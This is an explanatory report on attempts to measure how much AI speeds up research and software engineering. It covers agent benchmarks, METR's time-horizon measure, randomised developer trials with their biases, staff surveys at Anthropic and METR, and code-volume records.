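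Much of the contrast with NanoGPT comes from the starting code. Contestants had already made the NanoGPT code more than 30 times faster by record 78, whereas Anthropic's starting code leaves room for a 52-fold gain. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up. Companies that spend heavily on training have presumably removed the obvious waste from their code, so METR's small gains are probably a better guide to how much an agent would improve it. The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold gain on the same task is still good evidence that the models improved.

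In Anthropic's supervision experiment, the agents closed 97 per cent of the gap, while the two researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, two 40-hour weeks of human work would cost about $12,000, so the agents closed about four times as much of the gap for about one and a half times the money. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method.

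### A processor test without a human score

OpenAI has published a chip design test of five models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, the models rewrote the existing RTL to make the processor faster. In another, they designed a processor from written requirements and templates for its connections to the rest of the system.

OpenAI scored each design by throughput, the number of instructions it can execute per second. To calculate this, OpenAI took the geometric mean of the instructions completed per clock cycle on programs hidden from the models, then multiplied it by the highest clock rate the synthesis software estimated. A change that raises instructions per cycle from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the clock rate from 200 to 150 megahertz therefore reduces throughput from 100 million to 90 million instructions per second. The best throughput OpenAI observed for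 each processor counts as 1.0. A design scores zero if it fails a correctness check in simulation or takes up more than 16 times the original area.

The full test included 9,881 runs. With about 112,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors when improving existing RTL. All five models scored higher when they started from written requirements. OpenAI suggests this may be partly because the models could leave out features of the original designs, such as performance counters and some instructions, that add little speed on the test programs. It says a more realistic test would require those features, set a tighter area limit and check timing after physical synthesis.

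The area limit matters because PicoRV32 is deliberately compact, and an engineer who could make it 16 times as large would have many easy ways to speed it up. OpenAI doesn't report an engineer's score or how long an engineer would need, so the test can rank models but cannot show whether any of them would shorten a chip project.

### Time horizons and their limit

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50 per cent time horizon, METR's best-known measure, is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times per task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses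 50 per cent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and a model with that horizon still fails some two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original study, found that horizons at 80 per cent reliability are roughly a fifth as long as those at 50 per cent.

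METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but failures reduce the benefit. Suppose a task takes a person two hours, while an agent needs 20 minutes and succeeds half the time. Someone then spends ten minutes checking the result and does the whole task by hand if the agent failed. The average time is 20 + 10 + (0.5 × 120) = 90 minutes, so an agent that is six times as fast as a person makes the work only 1.33 times as fast.

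METR's test no longer has enough hard tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. To locate the 50 per cent point, METR needs enough tasks that a model usually fails as well as ones it usually completes. Since May 2026, it has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its result for Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours. METR could not reliably measure even a large improvement beyond that point.

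Estimates below the limit also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models had not changed. The estimated time for horizons to double, based on models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131.

### Paying experts to compete

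Longer tests with people are expensive. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) recruited 24 experts for eight AI research tasks at an average cost of $9,123 per attempt, or about $220,000 in total if each expert made one attempt. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of GPU time on one H100 and 120 hours of elapsed time. The experts and the tested models only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI agent wrote and ran the code for both, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison.

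Jaffe and Sherburn calculated how many times less processor time a model needed than the best expert on each task to reach the same score. For Anthropic's Opus 5.5, this multiplier averaged 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so the model would need about 17 hours of processor time to match a score that took the expert 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, about a thirtieth of the human cost. If a model is both better and cheaper at every budget, its cost curve never crosses the human one, so it no longer has an expenditure horizon. METR had anticipated this situation.

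This is the strongest evidence so far that an AI system can speed up a well-defined stretch of research. It fits with METR's modest results, because the TasteVal tasks were new and no community had spent two years improving the starting code. Opus 5.5 is also newer than any model METR tested. But the multiplier measures processor time, and it has doubled every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023.

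None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Nor did any of the experts' submissions, so these tasks may need only routine combinations of known methods. The experts were better at judging whether a gain was real. The strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied by chance, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

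### When nobody supplies the score

When a task comes with a clear score, part of the researcher's work is already done. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks and told the models only that a score existed. The multiplier for Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison, unlike the models, had seen their scores.

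*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without a score. The researchers gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when the data given to a model has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing power for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

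The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The reviewers found the literature searches impressive and some minor results interesting, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

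Although six days is far less than several months, the agents did not complete a research cycle, which ends only with a result that others can build on. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test Anthropic's strongest model and that some of the study's leaders doubt that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They have published the reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation, but are withholding the detailed records of one project until the original paper is public.

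How much this weakness slows AI research depends on how much of that research is open-ended. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, a kind of work that suits its models well. It also tested its models' judgement on 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn. Another Claude model, which knew how the work had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's proposed next step better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. A model that often improves on bad decisions could therefore still do harm if it also replaced good ones.

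### Sharing the machines

Most of these tests also give each agent its own hardware. METR's agents had 32 processors available throughout, while NanoGPT contestants commonly worked with one and moved to eight for final runs. In a company, agents and people share a limited number of machines, and an experiment may wait behind dozens of others.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a research project that an AI agent carried out over about ten weeks, with a person supervising for an hour or two a day during active periods. Waiting for machines and training models took roughly 90 per cent of the time, and the agent's own work took the rest. By Amdahl's law, an agent that did its part instantly would have sped up the project by a factor of only 1.11. Choosing better experiments could save more, because skipping an unneeded experiment also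 saves its queueing and training time.

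## Randomised trials of people working with and without AI

Randomised trials can measure how much faster engineers and researchers work with AI by randomly assigning tasks or people to groups with and without it, then comparing the groups. An agent's score when it works alone does not show this speedup, and many people work alongside AI instead of handing it whole projects. Comparing groups also avoids having one person do the same task with and without AI, where the second attempt would benefit from the first.

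### What a coin flip can establish

Suppose a programmer lists 100 tasks and flips a coin for each one to decide whether she may use AI. The two groups should then contain a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, so the average time for tasks done without AI is a fair estimate of how long the others would have taken without it. If she chose for herself, she might use AI mainly on easy tasks, and the comparison would then overstate how much time AI saved.

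Trials often report the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

If tasks average four hours with AI and five without, S is −20 per cent. The task speed-up is 1/(1 + S), or 1.25.

Even a perfect trial of this kind says little about a research cycle. It usually counts the hours someone works on a task, and leaves out the days a finished change waits for a reviewer or an experiment. In an observational study of over 100,000 developers, coding agents raised the number of lines written by 741 per cent but software releases by only 20 per cent, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*

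### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Most earlier trials found that AI helped, but their tasks or measures were open to question. In one, developers with AI were 56 per cent faster at building a very basic web server, a kind of program that probably appears many times in AI models' training data. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and also found that AI saved time. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that in trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, AI increased the number of pieces of work completed by 26 per cent, with most of the gain among junior developers. Those trials used real work, but this number can rise simply because people split their work into smaller pieces.

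*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR designed to avoid both problems. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

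Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task only after these steps, so AI could not affect what counted as a task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

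The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. The 19 per cent figure corrects for this.

Almost everyone had expected the opposite.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on task time | Task speed-up |
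|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% shorter | 1.64 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter | 1.61 |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter | 1.32 |
| The developers, after the trial | 20% shorter | 1.25 |
| Measured | 19% longer | 0.84 |

The developers were reasonably good at judging how long tasks would take relative to each other. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They misjudged only how AI affected those times, even after many hours of using it. Estimates based on people's impressions, such as those from Anthropic's staff survey, could therefore be wrong even about whether AI speeds work up or slows it down.

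*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of 45 studies of AI coding assistants, found a similar but smaller gap between perceived and measured productivity. In the studies that set out to measure productivity, 71 per cent of results based on perceptions were positive, compared with 55 per cent of objective results. The studies measured time in so many ways that the reviewers could compare only the direction of the effects, not their size.

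Screen recordings from METR's trial help explain why developers were slower with AI. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding that work and solving the problem by hand. The slowdown also seemed larger on familiar tasks, where developers needed little help, although the trial was too small to establish this firmly.

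When the developers could use AI, they wrote 47 per cent more code for each hour they had expected the tasks to take. Counting lines of code would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion.

Becker and colleagues checked for several possible flaws and found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down by a similar amount. The result is therefore good evidence about experts working on mature code they knew well, with the tools of February to June 2025. Becker and colleagues say it is compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected more reliable models to help even these developers.

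### A follow-up that METR does not trust

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools did better. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the raw results in February 2026.

| Developers | Effect of AI on task time | Confidence interval | Task speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
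| Second trial, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so even taken at face value these results do not establish a speed-up. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains that people still quote the 18 per cent as a finding. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the effect has grown.

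The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept random assignment.

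The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones.

### How missing tasks hide a speed-up

In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 3.6 hours each and the other three to one hour each. All ten take 40 hours without AI and 28.2 with it, so the true task speed-up is 1.42. The table shows what a trial would measure, on average, if she kept some of the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial.

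| Tasks held back | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 28.2 | 1.42 |
| One | 36 | 27.2 | 1.32 |
| Two | 32 | 26.2 | 1.22 |
| Three | 28 | 25.2 | 1.11 |

The coin flip is fair in every row, so the two groups are comparable, but randomising the submitted tasks does not make them representative of all her work.

Developers who refuse to take part widen the gap between the measured speedup and the true one. Suppose three developers like her each hold back their three best tasks, while a fourth, whose 40 hours of work AI would cut to 20, refuses to join. The trial still measures a speedup of 1.11, but the true speedup for all four is 1.53 (160 hours without AI divided by 104.6 hours with it).

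Tasks that developers abandon after random assignment also distort the result. Suppose each group has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The true averages are 2 hours with AI and 3.8 without, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If the developer never finishes the 20-hour task, it drops out of the data, both averages become 2 hours and the trial shows no speed-up. In METR's second trial, one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

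Task times also became hard to record, because developers worked on other things while an agent ran. A developer might start agents on three tasks, spend 20 minutes on each, and finish all three in an hour. If each task would take an hour by hand, recording the full hour for each shows no speed-up, while recording only the 20 minutes of attention shows a speed-up of 3.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found some support for METR's concern about the tasks developers held back. The speed-up was 6 per cent overall, but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the held-back tasks were of this kind, the overall figure is too low.

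METR concludes that the true effect was probably larger than in the raw data. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says newer models probably do speed developers up, but that this trial method "is now unreliable". Some flaws could also push the estimate up. Some developers said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. If they wrote fewer tests when using AI, for example, part of the measured time saving would come from doing less work.

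### Trials of later work, learning and research ideas

*Echoes of AI* (2025) tested whether code developed with AI is harder for other people to extend, which could offset some of the time saved in developing it. The experiment had 151 participants, most of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI. Others were randomly assigned one of the resulting programs and extended it without AI. The researchers found no consistent difference in how easily participants extended code developed with AI and code developed without it. This is mildly reassuring for research cycles, in which each round builds on the last, but the experiment covered only one handover on a small application.

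AI may also leave its users with a poorer understanding of the work. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that Anthropic tested this in a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished only slightly faster and averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. A researcher who understands an experiment less well might choose a worse one next, though the trial did not test this.

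There is less evidence on the earlier stages of research. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports an experiment on writing research proposals, in which human experts did not rate proposals significantly higher when researchers had worked with AI. The experiment measured the quality of the ideas, so it does not show whether AI helped people reach them sooner.

### No trial with chip engineers

There appears to be no published randomised trial of AI with professional chip engineers. The closest is a small experiment in *The Power of Large Language Models for Wireless Communication System Development* (2023), in which student volunteers completed three tasks in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Five of the 27 undergraduates and four of the 13 postgraduates used GPT. The uneven groups suggest that the students chose whether to use it, so those who did may have differed from the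 others in skill or enthusiasm.

Results from software may not carry over to chip design. *VeriInteresting* (2026) argues that hardware engineers have not seen comparable productivity gains, partly because plausible Verilog can pass simulation on its own and still cause timing faults that appear late in the project. But the paper tests models, not engineers, so it cannot establish whether the software results carry over.

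A trial that randomises single tasks would be feasible. If a chip team's overnight simulations produce dozens of failures, a coin flip could decide for each one whether the engineer may use AI to find the cause. The team would record when a fix passed the full set of tests. It would have to include every failure in the trial, even those that engineers would rather give to AI.

### The disowned materials study

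In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT released a paper on what it described as a randomised rollout of an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists at a large company. The tool supposedly led them to discover 44 per cent more materials and made the top tenth of scientists 81 per cent more productive, according to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*. Leading newspapers and economists took up the findings before any journal had published them.

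MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper thanked in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on its findings. MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn but, citing student privacy laws, did not publish the results of its investigation, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong.

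The paper's figures should therefore not be used as evidence, even as a rough guide. They had been influential partly because the paper claimed to follow real scientists from discovery through to products, which none of the trials described above does.

### Assigning whole projects, or delaying a new model

METR is considering several changes to the trial, each with a drawback. Giving every developer the same fixed task would stop them from withholding tasks, but the work would be less realistic. Shorter, better-paid trials might persuade more developers to accept random assignment. METR could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but more might refuse to join, and the trial would compare 57 developers instead of 800 tasks, making a real effect harder to detect. METR also plans to learn more from surveys and records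 of agents' work.

To measure a cycle speed-up, a trial would have to randomly assign whole projects to be done with or without AI and time them from the first idea to a tested result. The measured time would then include waiting, reviewing and repeated work. Assigning teams instead of individuals would also keep the AI-assisted group from filling the other group's review queue, provided the teams had separate reviewers.

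Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* that researchers can randomise whole papers. In 2024, they chose about half of 31,020 draft papers at random and sent AI-written feedback to each paper's authors. Those authors posted 12.55 per cent more revised versions over the next month than the authors in the other half, or only one extra revision per 200 papers. The trial did not measure speed, but it avoided METR's main problem because it offered some people extra help without forbidding anyone to use AI. It also counted everyone who was sent feedback, whether or not they opened it, so enthusiasts could not skew the comparison.

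The difficulty is finding enough projects. A standard rule of thumb gives the number needed in each group as:

n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is how much project lengths normally vary and δ is the difference the trial should be able to detect. If lengths vary by 30 per cent, detecting a cycle speed-up of 1.23, which shortens projects by 19 per cent, requires 16 × (30/19)², or about 40 projects per group and 80 in total. No company designs 80 comparable chips at once, but a large AI laboratory might well run 80 small algorithm experiments in a few months.

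Delaying access to a new model would make a trial easier for people to accept, because nobody would have to work without AI. Half the teams, chosen at random, would get the model immediately, and the rest would keep the previous one for another three months. The company would need to give both groups similar staff and computing power, and stop the first group from sharing the new model with the second. Waiting teams might postpone suitable work if they knew when they would get the model.

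This design measures only what the new model adds to the old one. If four successive models each gave a speed-up of 1.1 and the gains multiplied, the total speed-up would be 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, but each trial would measure only 1.1. A three-month delay is also only an eighth of a 24-month chip programme, so a chip company would have to measure something shorter, such as the time it takes to get a change accepted. In algorithm research, the same delay could cover a dozen week-long cycles.

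AI companies are well placed to run such a trial because they control when their own staff get each model. But METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic, which estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, relied on benchmark scores, staff polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

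## Surveys and work records from inside companies

If developers will no longer give up AI for a trial, researchers can still ask them how much it helps or examine the records their software already keeps. Both methods are cheap and cover ordinary work, and AI companies use both. But survey respondents must guess how they would have managed without AI, and records of lines written or hours run don't show how valuable the work was.

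### A survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

METR asked about value in three ways. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. METR meant the first and third questions to be roughly equivalent. For example, someone who would need two months to match one month's work should answer one half to the third. The answers to these two questions still differed noticeably, so a figure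 from any one question partly reflects its wording.

The sample may also be unusual. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 people, and AI has made 100 of them 3 times as productive and the other 900 only 1.2 times. If 10 people from each group reply, the average among the replies is 2.1, while the true average is 1.38. METR's respondents who used AI more did report larger gains, although that could also be because heavy use brings larger gains.

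METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the organisation's 2025 trial, in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR tentatively thinks this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but the staff may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

The largest claims were the least reliable. Seven people answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could review published work from two of them and is confident that both had overstated their gains.

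Relying on memory is a further problem. Asked the same question about each date, respondents put their value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in METR's trial believed at the time and well above the 0.84 that METR measured. The two groups did different work, so their experiences may have differed. But if respondents misjudged the effect in 2025, asking them to recall it cannot correct the mistake. Giving all three estimates in one sitting may also encourage them to describe a smooth rise.

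### Anthropic's fourfold estimate

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

The question excluded extra projects but not extra work within a project, such as more charts, more tests or a better tool for viewing the data. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys consider how long their current tasks would take by hand, which usually gives a higher number than estimating the gain in value.

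Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter reading of the 4x figure, under which Anthropic should be equally willing to keep its AI or to give it up in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, without tiring. A gain that large would drastically change the author's forecast of when much more powerful AI will arrive. A person who answers "4" in a quick poll has probably not considered that trade.

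Anthropic's earlier surveys were much smaller. For Claude Opus 4.6, fewer than 20 people gave estimates ranging from 1.3 to 8, with a median of 2. The rise from 2 to 4 may reflect a better model or different respondents. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey cited there was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the granularity and framing of its questions.

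The estimates have kept rising. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, some of the company's employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Typical answers were lower. METR's November review, which reported these polls, estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

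### When people change what they work on

AI changes which tasks people choose to do, so they can be many times faster at their current tasks and still produce only slightly more value. METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. Before AI, each document and each code change takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change. She still spends four hours on each activity, so she finishes four documents and eight code changes.

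Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 8/6, or 1.33. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed-up of 12/8, or 1.5. To calculate value, METR assumes that documents and code changes are equally important and that having plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other:

value = √(documents × code changes)

The value of a day's work rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, so her value uplift is 1.41. METR also works through a larger speedup, in which AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one.

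| Measure | Code changes 2 times as fast | Code changes 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on the tasks she did before AI | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value uplift | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speed-up on the tasks she does now | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Value uplift falls between the two speed-ups in both cases. The speed-up on old tasks understates it by ignoring the benefit of doing more of the tasks that now take less time, while the speed-up on new tasks overstates it because nobody would have done all that work if it had taken as long as before. Economists have known the same result since the 1920s from cost-of-living indices, which depend on whether one prices what people bought before or after a price change.

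The gap between speed and value widens when AI does a long task in a small fraction of the time. In an example from METR's survey, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so she is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth only as much as six hours of her ordinary work, the value of her week rises from 40 hours' worth to 42, an uplift of 1.05. METR calls tasks like this "Cadillac tasks", luxuries that people take on only because AI has made them quick.

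The ordering in the table depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and choosing their work accordingly. If the academic built the website because it was fun, and it was worth only two hours of ordinary work, she would still be 3.9 times as fast, but her week would be worth 5 per cent less than before.

### Eight times as much code

Records of finished code don't rely on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's shared code as in 2024. The rate had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

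Claude's share of merged lines cannot show how much human work it replaced, because the total has grown. If an engineer merges eight times as many lines as before and Claude writes 80 per cent of them, the remaining 20 per cent is 1.6 times the old total. Some of that remainder comes from other automatic tools or is Claude's work that the company's system failed to attribute, so people probably type much less than that. Even so, most of Claude's lines must be in addition to what engineers used to write.

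Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out the value uplift behind it, in an analysis with which some of his colleagues disagree. He assumes that research needs both code and other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. In the simplest version of his model, M is the increase in code, β is the share of working time that people spent on coding before AI, and the amount of other work stays the same. The value uplift U is then:

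U = M^β

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift, U, is the square root of 8, or 2.83. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 in two other cases, where code and other work are worse or better substitutes than this version assumes. If they are worse substitutes, researchers spend less time coding once it gets faster. An eightfold increase in code then implies that coding has become as much as 23 times as fast, which frees time for other work. If they are better substitutes, researchers spend more of the day coding, so a speed-up of around 5 is enough to explain the extra code.

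The assumptions about the code matter more. Kwa's rough central estimate, based on METR's 2025 trial, is that developers write 1.83 times as many lines per task with AI, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. He is also unsure how much time researchers used to spend coding. The table shows the results of his simple formula for several values of both quantities. The bottom row shows the result if three quarters of the lines add nothing useful.

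| Increase in useful code | 25% of time spent coding | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 4.4 times | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, which allows for the possibility that AI helps less with the most important code. He doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code when output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 in early 2026 and then 8. The model leaves out AI's help with work other than coding, which would raise the estimate. But it also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and Kwa concedes that they may write more code because they enjoy writing it with AI.

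Changes in the workforce also affect code per engineer. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on an internal Anthropic study published in October, says that junior staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent of employees in the company's technical departments. A more experienced workforce might produce more even with the same tools. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the same study found managers had doubled the number of code changes they made. Occasional coders lower the average, which may partly offset the effect of a more experienced workforce.

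### What people's sessions with an agent reveal

Lines of code are a crude measure partly because a line can take anywhere from a minute to a week to write. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Amy Deng instead estimated the time each piece of work required. She collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026.

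One language model summarised each transcript. Another then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to do the successful part of the work by hand. Deng told it to ignore failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. She estimated the time each person spent by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person had typed a message. Across the seven people, the estimated time by hand ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the estimated time spent.

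Deng treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the true productivity gain, for several reasons. People turn to the agent when they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out work where it would not have helped. They also use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. When one employee reviewed eight finished pieces of work, the ones they would not have done without AI made up about 47 per cent of the estimated manual time. On the 34 transcripts used to check the model, it usually gave longer estimates than people did and was often wrong by a factor of two or three. It also estimated the time a general engineer would need, whereas staff mostly work on what they know best.

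The ten-minute windows may push the ratio up further. If someone reads the agent's output for half an hour without typing, most of that time isn't counted. Time when the agent runs unattended is also left out, so a high ratio means a task needed little human attention, not that it finished sooner.

Work outside the transcripts reduces the gain further. In Deng's example, a researcher is 4 times as fast during four hours of coding and gains nothing in four hours of meetings. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the overall speed-up is 2.5. But that figure is based on the new mix of tasks. If the researcher used to spend four hours a day coding and four in meetings, the same coding now takes one hour and the whole day's work takes five, a speed-up of 8/5, or 1.6.

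The person with the highest ratio averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running several agents at once may save a lot of time, but the tasks added alongside the main one may be the least valuable.

The research organisation Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its estimates of the engineering effort behind code written with AI. Without AI, it says, engineers "would build less, or build differently". The time needed to reproduce everything they built without AI is therefore an upper bound on the time they saved.

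### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked work beyond writing code, through to releasing software. They combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with data on which AI tools those developers used. They compared how developers' activity changed after adopting a tool with how it changed for similar developers over the same period. This removes trends that affect everyone, but not the bias that arises if developers adopt a tool just as a busy project starts.

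MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The IT Brew figures given earlier appear to come from the same study and to use a different measure of activity.

If activity grows 2.8-fold and releases grow 1.3-fold, each release involves about 2.2 times as much activity as before. Some of the extra activity may have improved the releases, but users did not download more. It may also have gone into repairs, unfinished projects or code that does the same job in more lines. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because a team can publish on a fixed schedule however much code it writes, but they are closer than lines of code to the tested result that ends a research cycle.

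### Anthropic's automation index

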